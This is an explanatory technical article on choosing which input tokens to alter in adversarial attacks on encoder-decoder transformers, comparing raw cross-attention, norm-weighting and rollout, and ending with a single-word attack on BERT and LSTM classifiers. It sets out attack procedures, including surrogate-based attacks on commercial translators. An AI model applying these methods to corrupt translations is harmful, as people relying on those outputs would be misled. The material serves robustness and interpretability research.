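# Using attention scores to choose which tokens to attack in transformer sequence-to-sequence models

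## Encoder-decoder transformers, cross-attention and adversarial inputs

An encoder-decoder transformer is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, such as a French sentence into an English one or a recording into a transcript. Its encoder converts the input into a list of vectors. Its decoder uses those vectors to produce the output one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the decoder computes cross-attention weights, which determine how much each input position contributes to a mixture that the decoder uses to predict the next token.

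An adversarial attack on an encoder-decoder transformer is a small, deliberate change to the input that makes the output wrong. To choose which tokens to change, some attackers rank the input tokens by cross-attention weight and change the highest-ranked ones. Whether this is a sensible way to choose depends on where the weights come from and what counts as a successful attack.

### One sentence through the model

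*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation model. The French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") has four tokens if each word and the question mark count as one. The model looks up a vector for each token, 512 numbers long in the base version, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Six encoder layers then process the four vectors. Each layer applies self-attention, in which every position takes in a weighted mixture of the vectors at all four positions, followed by a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The encoder outputs one vector per position, but each now includes information from the other positions, so the vector at "faire" no longer represents only that word.

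The decoder begins with a start marker and has to produce "Why". Like the encoder, it has six layers, each with three parts. The first part, masked self-attention, mixes in the output tokens so far. The mask blocks later positions because the decoder receives the whole English sentence during training and could otherwise copy the answer. The second part, cross-attention, is the only place where information from the French sentence enters the decoder. The third is a feed-forward network. After the last layer, a linear map and a softmax (a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers summing to 1) give a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If "Why" has the highest probability, it is added to the decoder's input for the next step, and the process repeats for "do", "this" and the question mark.

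Every attention step in the model follows one formula:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$ are vectors known as queries, the rows of $K$ are keys, the rows of $V$ are values, and $d$ is the length of a query or key. In self-attention all three come from the same sequence. In cross-attention the queries come from the decoder, while the keys and values come from the encoder's output. For output position $t$ and input position $j$, the formula unpacks to

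$$\alpha_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_t=\sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\,v_j$$

where $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the attention weight and $o_t$ is the mixture that the decoder receives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the step for "Why" the four French positions have scaled scores of 2, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65, 1 and 1, and dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.67, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.09. Two thirds of the weight sits on "Pourquoi". It is tempting to conclude that "Pourquoi" mattered most for "Why", and an attack that ranks tokens by attention depends on that conclusion. The formula on its own doesn't guarantee it, since $o_t$ depends on the values as well as the weights: a position with a large weight and a very short value vector adds next to nothing.

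Dividing the dot products by $\sqrt{d}$ is meant to help training. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so scores tend to grow in magnitude as $d$ increases. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, and they scaled the scores to counteract this.

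Each attention layer has eight heads. Each head has its own learned projections of the queries, keys and values down to 64 dimensions, and computes its own attention weights. The layer concatenates the eight results and multiplies them by another learned matrix. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability as a side benefit, having inspected the attention patterns and found that individual heads had learned different tasks, many apparently related to syntax or meaning. Having many heads also complicates the attack, because the attacker must reduce all their weights to one score per French token. Six decoder layers with eight heads each give 48 sets of cross-attention weights per output token, so four input tokens and four output tokens give 768 weights.

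Encoder-decoders are still used for translation and speech recognition. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, built one with 3 billion parameters that translates from 1,600 languages into 250. The speech recogniser that Cohere (2026) released in March is an encoder-decoder with cross-attention, and the NVIDIA model described in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) has broadly the same layout. Most large language models are decoder-only, a design that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call dominant in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*. These models have no separate cross-attention. When one of them translates, the prompt, the source and the translation form a single sequence, and only self-attention carries information between tokens (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Decoder-only*).

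### Adversarial examples for text

In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) define an adversarial example as an altered input on which a model fails in some prespecified way, although it handles the original as expected. Their running example comes from an attack by Wallace and colleagues on an English-to-German translator. The model translates "Save me it's over 100°F" correctly, but if 100 is changed to 102, the German sentence gives the temperature as a mild 22°C.

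Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. Text has no equivalent, because a reader can generally notice even one changed character. Changing one word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers can measure the distance between two images by subtracting their pixel values, but there is no agreed measure of the distance between two sentences.

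Roth and colleagues, building on a framework by Morris and colleagues, divide a token-changing attack into four parts:

- The goal is the failure that the attacker wants to produce.
- The search method sets which changes to try and in what order. Position selection, the choice of tokens to change, belongs here.
- The transformations are the edits available, most often the replacement of a token by a synonym, a misspelling or a word that a language model proposes.
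- The constraints rule out edits that the attacker would not accept. If the meaning has to survive, "102°F" is out and "above 100°F" is allowed. If the sentence only has to look innocent, "102°F" is fine.

An attacker can pick tokens to attack in sentence order, at random, or from most to least important. The importance ranking may come from gradients, from attention, or from deleting each token and measuring the effect.

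An experiment in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between choosing which token to attack and choosing its replacement. They ran a gradient-based attack on French-to-English models under three replacement rules. In the sentence "Pourquoi faire cela ?", the unrestricted attack changed "Pourquoi" to "construisant" ("building"). When the replacement had to be one of the ten nearest words in the model's embedding space, it became "interrogez" ("interrogate"). When the attack could only swap letters within the word, it produced "Puorquoi". All three attacks changed the same word, but a French reader would judge the results very differently. Comparing two complete attacks therefore reveals little about position selection unless both use the same replacements and constraints.

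An untargeted attack on a translation model tries to make the output as bad as possible by some score. A targeted attack tries to cause a particular error: making a chosen word appear, as in the 22°C example, making a chosen word disappear, or changing every token of the original translation.

Attacks are also commonly classified by what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the victim model's parameters and internal values, including its attention weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Commercial translators are black boxes, and *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) reports attacks on those of Google, Baidu and Alibaba. In the cases where an attack would do real harm, the attacker therefore cannot read the victim's cross-attention weights and has to take them from a surrogate, a different model that is open to inspection.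 Surrogates work for at least some attacks. In *TransFool*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) computed adversarial sentences on one translation model and found that they also fooled others, even when the two models translated into different languages. That attack used the surrogate's gradients, though, so it does not show whether attention rankings carry over equally well.

### What counts as a successful attack on a translation

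An attack on a classifier succeeds if a harmless edit flips the label, such as from positive to negative for a film review. In translation, success is a matter of degree, because a sentence has many good translations and an unlimited number of bad ones, most of them only partly bad. Roth and colleagues found no standard goals for attacks on sequence-to-sequence models. A worse problem is that the correct output changes when the input does. Michel and colleagues give the example of an attacker who turns "he's very adversarial" into "he's very friendly", an edit that will rightly change the translation completely.

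Their criterion is that an adversarial example must preserve meaning on the source side and destroy it on the target side. To make this measurable they use two similarity scores between 0 and 1. Write $x$ for the original source and $\hat{x}$ for the altered one, $y$ for a human reference translation, and $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$ for the model's translations of $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The source score $s_{src}(x,\hat{x})$ measures how much of the original meaning survives the edit. On the target side, let $s_{before}$ be the similarity of $y_M$ to the reference $y$, and $s_{after}$ the similarity of $\hat{y}_M$ to the same reference. The damage to the translation is the relative fall from the first to the second, or zero if the score did not fall:

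$$d_{tgt}=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{s_{after}}{s_{before}}\right)$$

An attack succeeds if $s_{src}+d_{tgt}>1$, that is, if it destroys more of the translation's meaning than of the source's. $d_{tgt}$ is the relative fall in the translation's score, so that results are comparable between easy language pairs, which start from high scores, and hard ones.

Human judgement is the standard for scoring similarity, but it is slow and expensive, so most researchers use formulas. BLEU, the most common, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference and penalises translations that are too short. It requires exact matches, so it gives no credit for a correct synonym. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and for words with the same stem, where the language has the necessary resources. The chrF score counts shared sequences of characters instead of words, so a different ending on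 the right word lowers the score only slightly.

Michel and colleagues checked BLEU, METEOR and chrF against human ratings of 900 French sentence pairs and 1,200 English ones, drawn mostly from their attacks. BLEU had a correlation of 0.415 with the human ratings in French and 0.357 in English. METEOR reached 0.440 and 0.478, and chrF 0.586 and 0.497. The correlation was highest for chrF in both languages, but none of the three metrics is a close substitute for human ratings.

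They then let each version of the attack change three words per sentence. For the word-based transformer translating French into English, on a scale of 0 to 100, the results were as follows (the sums are simple additions, and a sum above 100 is a success):

| Replacement rule | Source similarity (chrF) | Relative fall in translation chrF | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 73.23 | 24.68 | 97.91 |
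| Nearest neighbours | 77.88 | 18.59 | 96.47 |
| Letter swaps | 87.02 | 21.75 | 108.77 |

The unrestricted attack damaged the translations most, but it failed the test because it damaged the source even more. Only letter swaps passed consistently across the language pairs and models. Some of their advantage may come from the metric, since a character-based score is lenient towards swapped letters; with METEOR, the nearest-neighbour edits kept more of the source meaning in Czech and German. For any attack, including those that use attention, a large fall in BLEU is evidence of a strong attack only if the source keeps its meaning.

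The scores can also be misleading for single sentences. Michel and colleagues list as a failed attack one case where letter swaps in "C'était en Juillet 1969." changed the output of an older, recurrent model from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The new output is ungrammatical and omits the month, yet the measured damage is zero, apparently because the reference begins with "This is".

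Scores based on embeddings are meant to reflect meaning more closely. A language model converts each word or sentence into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, so a paraphrase can score well without sharing a word with the original. The threshold for success has to be calibrated. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets it at the lowest similarity between the sentence the victim is meant to produce and six paraphrases of that sentence written by ChatGPT. Roth and colleagues point out that word embeddings also place opposites such as "fast" and "slow" close together, because they occur in similar contexts.

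Even with better scores, the reference translation would still be a translation of the original sentence and might be wrong for the altered one. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, discuss a Chinese sentence in which an edit replaces "huge" with "light". For such cases, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had proposed dropping the reference, translating the altered sentence into English and back, and checking how closely the result matches it. In this example the English translation was good but the translation back into Chinese was bad, so the method would have wrongly attributed the error to the Chinese-to-English model. Lai and colleagues therefore add a second round trip that starts from the English side, and accept an example only if little is lost in that second trip.

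*Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024) uses a simpler approach for attacks that try to remove the translation of one chosen word from the output. The attacker may change any source word except that one, so its correct translation still belongs in the output and no reference for the whole sentence is needed. This rule limits which positions the attacker can select, and it is awkward for attention-based attacks because the chosen word may well have the highest cross-attention weight.

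## How attention weights become a ranking of input tokens

For "Pourquoi faire cela ?", the base transformer computes 768 cross-attention weights. An attacker choosing which of the four tokens to change needs one score per token. The arithmetic for reducing the weights to four scores is simple, but it involves several choices that can affect which token ranks highest.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the unaltered sentence and let it write its own output.
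2. Save the cross-attention weights. Each head in each decoder layer gives one matrix, with a row for every output token and a column for every input token. Each row sums to 1.
3. Average the matrices over a chosen set of layers and heads.
4. Reduce the averaged matrix to a single row, for example by adding up its rows.
5. Merge the scores of subwords (the pieces into which the model splits rarer words) into one score per word.
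6. Change the $k$ words with the highest scores, or draw words at random with probabilities proportional to their scores.

Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, write the averaging step in a general form. If $A^{(\ell,h)}$ is the matrix of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $S$ is the chosen set of layer-head pairs, the average is

$$\bar{A}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(\ell,h)\in S}A^{(\ell,h)}$$

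The attention weights can come from a single head, all the heads of one layer, or every head in the model. In one study of speech models, averages over heads agreed better with an independent measure of importance than single heads did, and weights from the early decoder layers agreed poorly with that measure. But averaging can hide a strong signal from one head. If one head out of 48 gives a word a weight of 0.9, it adds less than 0.02 to the word's average.

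Now suppose that a three-word sentence has a three-token translation, and that the averaged matrix contains these invented weights:

| | Input word 1 | Input word 2 | Input word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output token 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Output token 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Output token 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Column sum | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The first output token's weights put word 1 far ahead, while the column sums put word 2 first and word 1 only just ahead of word 3. One reason to use only the first row, as Zeng and Xiong (2021) did in *An Empirical Study on Adversarial Attack on NMT*, is that the decoder builds on the first token, so an error there can spoil the rest of the sentence. Adding up the rows better suits an attacker who wants as many wrong tokens as possible. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Attacking neural machine translations via hybrid attention learning*,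 with weights from a surrogate model. However, the sum is biased towards source words that turn into several output tokens, because they can collect weight from each one.

The method of choosing a word from the scores also matters. An attacker who takes the word with the highest column sum always changes word 2. Sampling in proportion to the column sums changes word 2 43% of the time and the other two words 30% and 27% of the time, which is close to choosing uniformly at random. Sampling from the first row favors one word much more strongly, with word 1 chosen 70% of the time.

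Another way to reduce the matrix is to take the largest weight in each column, which gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 and ranks word 1 first again. The choice can also matter when combining heads. If the three rows were three heads at a single output step, their average would rank word 2 first and their maximum would rank word 1 first. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, define both versions for text classifiers and warn that they can give very different results. Both can also disagree with other methods. For one film review in the paper, both ranked "popular" as the most important word, while all five scores based on gradients or on altering the text ranked some other word first.

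A smaller problem is that some words are split into several tokens. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) studies a German-to-English model that splits the surname "Burtone" into "bur", "t" and "one". *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), an analysis of the text encoder BERT, gives a common rule, which is to sum the attention to a word's pieces and average the attention from them. Each row then still sums to 1. In translation, this means summing the columns for a split input word and averaging the rows for a split output word. Without the averaging, "Burtone" would count three times in the column sums.

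Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, a method for detecting adversarial text, also sum over the pieces of each input word before taking the top $k$, so that words with a complex structure count in proportion. Summing favours words that the tokeniser splits, which are mostly rare ones. For example, three pieces with 0.06 each add up to 0.18 and outrank a whole word with 0.15. Averaging would give the split word 0.06 and rank it below the whole word.

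### Why the weight is a reasonable guess

Consider how a small change in one encoder vector $h_j$ affects the output of a single attention head at one output step. The head has query $q$, computes a key $k_j=W_Kh_j$ and a value $v_j=W_Vh_j$ from each encoder vector, and outputs $o=\sum_j\alpha_jv_j$.

First, the value $v_j$ moves, and the output moves $\alpha_j$ times as far. This effect contributes $\alpha_jW_V$ to the derivative. Second, the key moves, which changes the score $q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$. If the score rises, the softmax gives position $j$ more weight and takes it from all the other positions in proportion to what they had. The output therefore moves towards $v_j$, at a rate of $\alpha_j(v_j-o)$ per unit of score. The score itself changes with $h_j$ at the rate $W_K^Tq/\sqrt{d}$. Putting the two effects together gives

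$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial h_j}=\alpha_j\left[W_V+\frac{(v_j-o)(W_K^Tq)^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right]$$

The attention weight $\alpha_j$ multiplies the whole bracket, so if it is close to zero, small changes at position $j$ barely affect the head, unless $v_j$ is extremely far from $o$. This is the best argument for ranking by attention, but it works better for ruling words out than for ordering those at the top, because when the weight is large, the size of the effect still depends on the bracket.

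The derivation treats the query $q$ as fixed. This is exact in the first decoder layer, where $q$ depends only on the output so far. In higher layers, $q$ also contains information from the source sentence through cross-attention in the layers below, so a change in $h_j$ can also change $q$.

Lopardo and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a whole model, though a very small one. Their sentiment classifier has a single attention layer with $K$ heads. Each head uses one query, which belongs to a special classification token, and a linear layer $W_\ell$ turns its output into a number. The average of these numbers over the heads is the prediction $f$, positive for a good review. For the embedding $e_t$ of the token at position $t$, the gradient is

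$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_t^{(i)}\left[(W_\ell^{(i)}W_V^{(i)})^T+\frac{W_\ell^{(i)}(v_t^{(i)}-o^{(i)})}{\sqrt{d}}(W_K^{(i)})^Tq^{(i)}\right]$$

This is the same bracket as before, passed through the final layer and averaged over heads. Each head's weight multiplies that head's own bracket, so an attacker who averages the weights first can no longer match each weight to its effect. Even so, the theorem helps explain why attention and gradient scores often correlate. According to Lopardo and colleagues, average attention in this model correlates with the mean of the gradient's components and with the sum of their absolute values, but maximum attention has no such relationship to the gradient's Euclidean length. They add that these results may not hold in deeper models.

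In the formula, an attention weight is always positive, but $W_\ell$ can make a word's contribution negative or cancel it, so the weight alone doesn't show the direction of the contribution or whether there is one. Direction matters a great deal when attacking a classifier, because deleting a word that counted against the predicted label only makes the model more certain. It matters less for an untargeted attack on a translation, where a change in almost any direction may do damage, but it matters again for a targeted attack.

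For a deeper model, Lopardo and colleagues ran an experiment instead of proving a theorem. They trained a classifier with six layers and six heads on film reviews, and it reached 82% accuracy. They then compared its average first-layer attention with scores from LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. On the one review they show, the correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 after they took the absolute values of the LIME scores. This is a real relationship between attention and LIME scores, but a single review doesn't establish that it holds for others.

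The other argument for using attention is that the model computes the weights anyway, so the attacker needs only a forward pass. Papi and colleagues needed about 2.5 minutes on one GPU to run their smallest speech recogniser and extract its attention, compared with about 27 hours to compute saliency maps. This comparison overstates attention's advantage, because their saliency method masks parts of the input 20,000 times, while a gradient needs only a backward pass on top of the forward one. Anyone who can read a model's attention weights can usually compute its gradients too, so using attention often saves an attacker only that backward pass.

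### What the weight leaves out

Attackers don't nudge encoder vectors. They replace or delete words, and these are large changes. Deletion is the easier one to work out. If position $j$ disappears and nothing else changes, the softmax scales up the remaining weights until they sum to 1 again, and the head's output shifts by

$$o_{-j}-o=\frac{\alpha_j(o-v_j)}{1-\alpha_j}$$

where $o_{-j}$ is the output without position $j$. The shift grows with the weight, but it also grows with the distance between the word's value and the output. Take three words with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let their values be single numbers, 2, 5 and −2. The output is $1.2+1.5-0.2=2.5$.

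| | Weight | Value | Shift if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Word 2 | 0.3 | 5 | −1.07 |
| Word 3 | 0.1 | −2 | 0.50 |

Deleting word 2 changes the output most, although word 1 has twice its weight. Word 1's value is close to the output $o$, so deleting it changes little. If $v_j=o$, deletion has no effect, whatever the weight. The derivative at such a position is still $\alpha_jW_V$, which can be large. Gradients and deletion can therefore give different results even within a single head, and a gradient does not necessarily predict the effect of deleting a whole word better than attention does.

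Replacement brings in something that neither the old weight nor the old value contains. The new word has its own key and its own value, $v'$. If it draws the weight $\alpha'$, the head's output becomes

$$o'=(1-\alpha')\,o_{-j}+\alpha'v'$$

The old word's weight does not appear in this formula. Suppose the attacker replaces word 3, which has the lowest weight and the smallest deletion shift. The new word has the same value, −2, but its key matches the query better, which raises the scaled score by 2.3. The softmax gives the new word a weight of 0.53 instead of 0.1. The output falls from 2.5 to 0.37, about twice the shift from deleting word 2.

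The attacker might find an equally disruptive replacement for word 1 or word 2. As $\alpha'$ approaches 1, the output approaches $v'$ whichever position the new word occupies, so the choice of position matters less within the head. Position selection should therefore matter most when the replacement is tightly constrained. A close synonym is likely to have a key and a value similar to the original's, in which case the old weight still gives some information about the new one. This may not hold for a misspelling, because a subword model can break "Puorquoi" into several pieces, each with its own key.

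The LIME formula that Lopardo and colleagues derive for their one-layer model contains the same idea. For long documents in which every token is different, each head gives the word at position $t$ a score of approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,W_\ell\,(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha'_t v'_t)$$

and the word's LIME score is the average over the heads. Here $\alpha'_t$ and $v'_t$ are the weight and value of the placeholder for unknown words that LIME puts in place of the original. If weight times value is about the same for both, the word scores near zero, however much attention it had. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses LIME should choose the placeholder with care. For an attacker the lesson is broader, since a position can be a poor choice for one replacement and a good one for another.

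### What the ranking assumes

An attacker who turns raw cross-attention weights into a list of words to change makes at least six assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

- Within a layer, a larger weight means a larger influence. The three-word example breaks this one, simply because the values differ.
- The encoder's vector at a position still stands for the token at that position. Cross-attention weights apply to encoder outputs, which have been through several layers of mixing. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, estimate that a token supplies 41% of the final vector at its own position in one translation model and just over 47% in another.
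- Averaging over heads and layers keeps the signal. Different layers may be doing different jobs, though. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, looked at a German-to-English model that had just written "a" and was about to write "student". Early decoder layers gave high weight to "ein", the source of the word already written, and later layers to "Schüler", the source of the next one. Adding up all the rows largely hides the problem, because the weight on "ein" only arrives one row late. It may be worse for an attack that uses only the first row. At that step the decoder has nothing but a start marker as input, so there is no earlier word for the early layers to match.
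- The influence of a small change predicts the effect of swapping a word. The replacement example shows how far apart the two can be.
- Attention sinks do not fill the top ranks. A sink is a token that draws high weight and contributes little. In the models of Ferrando and Costa-jussà, the sink was the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop, with a value vector close to zero. Errors in which an output token aligned with one of these two made up 60.6% of all alignment errors in the best layer.
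- If the weights come from a surrogate, they resemble the victim's. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the same model on the same data with five random seeds. In one of the five, the full stop had taken over as the sink from the end-of-sentence token. A real surrogate usually differs from its victim in much more than the seed.

The obvious way to deal with sinks is to remove their columns, and an attacker has little use for an end-of-sentence token anyway. Rescaling the rows afterwards would be a mistake, however. Suppose a row gives 0.9 to the end-of-sentence token and 0.06 and 0.04 to two words. According to Ferrando and Costa-jussà, the model is then using almost nothing from the source and relying on the output it has already generated. Rescaling would turn 0.06 and 0.04 into 0.6 and 0.4, and the row would count as much as one where the prediction depends entirely on the source.

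Papi and colleagues deal with sinks differently, normalising the weights of each audio frame to a common mean and variance. This suits their purpose of comparing whole matrices. It would be useless for an attacker who adds up the rows, because if every column has a mean of zero across the output tokens, every column also sums to zero and the sums can't be used to rank the inputs.

### Norm-weighted attention

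Kobayashi and colleagues propose a correction that takes the values into account. The model multiplies each head's output by a matrix $W_O$ before using it, so what position $j$ finally contributes is the vector $\alpha_jf(x_j)$, with

$$f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the encoder's vector at that position, written as a row, and $b_V$ is a constant vector that some implementations add. Their score is the length, or norm, of this contribution, $\lVert\alpha_jf(x_j)\rVert$. A token with a large weight and a very short vector gets a low score. In the deletion example, treating the values as the final contributions, the scores are 1.2, 1.5 and 0.2. Word 2 comes first, then word 1, then word 3, which is also the order of the deletion shifts.

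With several heads, the score for position $j$ is $\lVert\sum_h\alpha_j^hf^h(x_j)\rVert$. The sum is inside the norm, so two heads' contributions to the decoder's vector can cancel if they point in opposite directions. An average of raw weights can't reflect this cancellation because the weights are never negative.

Kobayashi and colleagues first measured the effect of this correction in BERT, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In a typical head, the length of $f(x)$ varied by about 22% around its mean, which is not enough to reorder words whose weights are far apart. The correction had its largest effects on special tokens. For the separator token that BERT puts between passages, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69 (1 would mean the same order, −1 the reverse). The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06, or almost none, for ordinary words. High weights on separators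 and punctuation therefore tend to go with short vectors, which keeps the contribution of these tokens small.

They also found that frequent words have shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. If translation models behave similarly, norm-weighting should move words such as "the" and "of" down the list, which is probably what an attacker wants.

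For translation, Kobayashi and colleagues tested the scores on word alignment. For each English word, they took the German word with the highest score and compared the pairs with human annotations. They measured the alignment error rate, where lower is better, and averaged it over five training runs.

| Alignment error rate, German to English | Raw weights | Norm-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer, matching the word about to be written | 47.7 | 41.4 |
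| Best layer, matching the word just written | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Average over layers, matching the word about to be written | 68.4 | 62.9 |

Norm-weighting helped in every case, mainly because some output words no longer aligned with the end-of-sentence token, but the choice of layer mattered more than the choice of score. An attacker who uses norms but averages scores across good and bad layers may do worse than one who uses raw weights from a good layer. Picking a single head is even riskier. When Kobayashi and colleagues used the head with the largest average contribution to align input tokens with the word just written, the error rate was 23.6 to 25.7 in four training runs and 77.5 in the fifth.

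Alignment is also only a proxy for a word's effect on the output, which is what an attacker wants to know. A German word can be the correct counterpart of an English word that the model would have guessed from the rest of the sentence anyway. Even within one head, norm-weighting does not measure the effect of deletion. If the weights stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 but the values change to 4, 5 and −1, the norm-weighted scores are 2.4, 1.5 and 0.1, in the same order as the weights. The output is 3.8, and the deletion shifts are −0.30, −0.51 and 0.53, which is the opposite order by size. The orders differ because the norm-weighted score measures the size of a word's contribution to the mixture, not how much the mixture would change without it.

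### Attention rollout

Using norms does not correct for the encoder's mixing of information between tokens. If half of the vector at "faire" comes from other words, a high score for that position is weak evidence that "faire" itself is important. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* to trace the weights back to the original tokens.

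*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes the method, which treats the model as a network. Every token and intermediate vector is a node, and the attention weights are the strengths of the links between one layer and the next. The amount of an input token that reaches a later vector is calculated by multiplying the weights along each path between them and adding the products. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices does this for all tokens at once.

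There is one adjustment. A transformer layer adds its input to the output of its attention step, through a link known as a residual connection, so each position keeps some of its own content regardless of the weights. Abnar and Zuidema account for this by mixing the attention matrix $W^{(\ell)}$ of each layer, averaged over heads, half and half with the identity matrix $I$:

$$A^{(\ell)}=0.5\,W^{(\ell)}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

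Row $i$ of $R$ gives the estimated share of each input token in the final vector at position $i$.

Combining layers can change how the words rank. Suppose a two-word sentence passes through a two-layer encoder, and both layers have the same matrix after the adjustment. In each layer, position 1 takes 0.6 from itself and 0.4 from position 2, while position 2 takes 0.2 from position 1 and 0.8 from itself. Two paths lead from word 1 to the final vector at position 1. One stays at position 1 and has strength $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. The other goes through position 2 and has strength $0.2\times0.4=0.08$. Word 1 therefore makes up 0.44 of that vector and word 2 makes up 0.56, so word 2 ranks first even though position 1 takes more from itself in each layer. At position 2, the shares are 0.28 for word 1 and 0.72 for word 2.

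Suppose the decoder gives cross-attention weights of 0.7 to position 1 and 0.3 to position 2. Ranked by raw weight, word 1 comes first by a wide margin. Tracing the weights back to the input words reverses the ranking, because word 1 accounts for $0.7\times0.44+0.3\times0.28=0.39$ of the mixture and word 2 for 0.61.

Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders, so multiplying cross-attention by the encoder's shares like this goes beyond their work. Ferrando and colleagues worked out the full version for encoder-decoders, called ALTI+. Source information reaches a decoder layer both directly, through that layer's cross-attention, and indirectly, through decoder vectors that took it in at lower layers. ALTI+ accounts for both by multiplying each layer's cross-attention by the encoder's shares and then adding what arrives through the decoder's self-attention.

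Ferrando and colleagues also replace the attention weights themselves. They write the output of each attention block, including the residual connection and the rescaling step that follows it, as a sum of one vector per input. The closer an input's vector is to the total, the larger its share. This avoids the fixed half-and-half split, which isn't based on what a particular model does with a particular sentence. In the fifth decoder layer of a German-to-English model, the new shares gave an alignment error rate of 38.8, compared with 41.4 for norms and 47.7 for raw weights. That result covers only the replacement for the cross-attention weights, before any tracing back through the encoder.

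The direct evidence for rollout comes from a simpler task. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and computed the rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. But raw attention in the first layer, where no mixing has happened yet, had a correlation of 0.69. The experiment supports the idea that mixing makes raw weights less reliable, but it also suggests that on an easy task the first layer's weights do nearly as well as rollout. Cross-attention can't avoid mixing in this way because it is computed over the encoder's final output.

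The benefit almost vanished on a harder task. In a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) trained to classify sentiment, the correlation with gradient scores was 0.09 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema caution that the method makes many simplifying assumptions. For example, it ignores the value vectors, so it counts the full attention weight of a sink even when the sink's value vector is near zero.

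Tuck and Verma compared rollout with gradients on adversarial text. Their detector ranks the words of a text, masks the top 20 one at a time, and uses the changes in the model's internal vectors to decide whether someone has tampered with the text. They found that gradients were better than rollout at placing the altered words near the top. For a news classifier under three different attacks, the detector scored 0.85, 0.89 and 0.90 with gradient rankings. With rollout it scored 0.71, 0.80 and 0.77, about the same as with words chosen at random (0.72, 0.78 and 0.78). Rollout did slightly better than gradients only once, against a character-level attack on a second classifier. Tuck and Verma added up the rollout scores over all positions instead of using only the position that feeds the classifier, which may have made the rankings less precise. Their test also measures how well a ranking finds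 words that other attacks had already chosen by their own methods and changed.

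## Attacking the most and least attended word in BERT and LSTM classifiers

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, tested attention rankings directly on text classifiers by changing the top-ranked word, checking whether the output changed, and then doing the same with the bottom-ranked word. These classifiers have no decoder and therefore no cross-attention, so the rankings came from self-attention in BERT and from the attention layer of an LSTM, an older, recurrent network that reads a text word by word and carries a running state forward.

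### The attack

Hsieh and colleagues suspected that these models rely so heavily on attention that changing the word with the highest or lowest score could undermine the prediction. Their attack changes a single word:

1. Run the classifier on the text and read off the attention scores.
2. Pick the word with the highest score or, in the opposite version, the lowest.
3. Replace it with a random word from the vocabulary and check the prediction.
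4. If the prediction is still right, try another random word in the same place, and continue until it flips.

In the LSTM, the attention layer gives each word one weight, and the weighted mixture goes straight to the final classification layer. In BERT, the attention score is the average over the 12 heads of the first layer. Hsieh and colleagues don't specify how they reduced the averaged matrix to one score per word.

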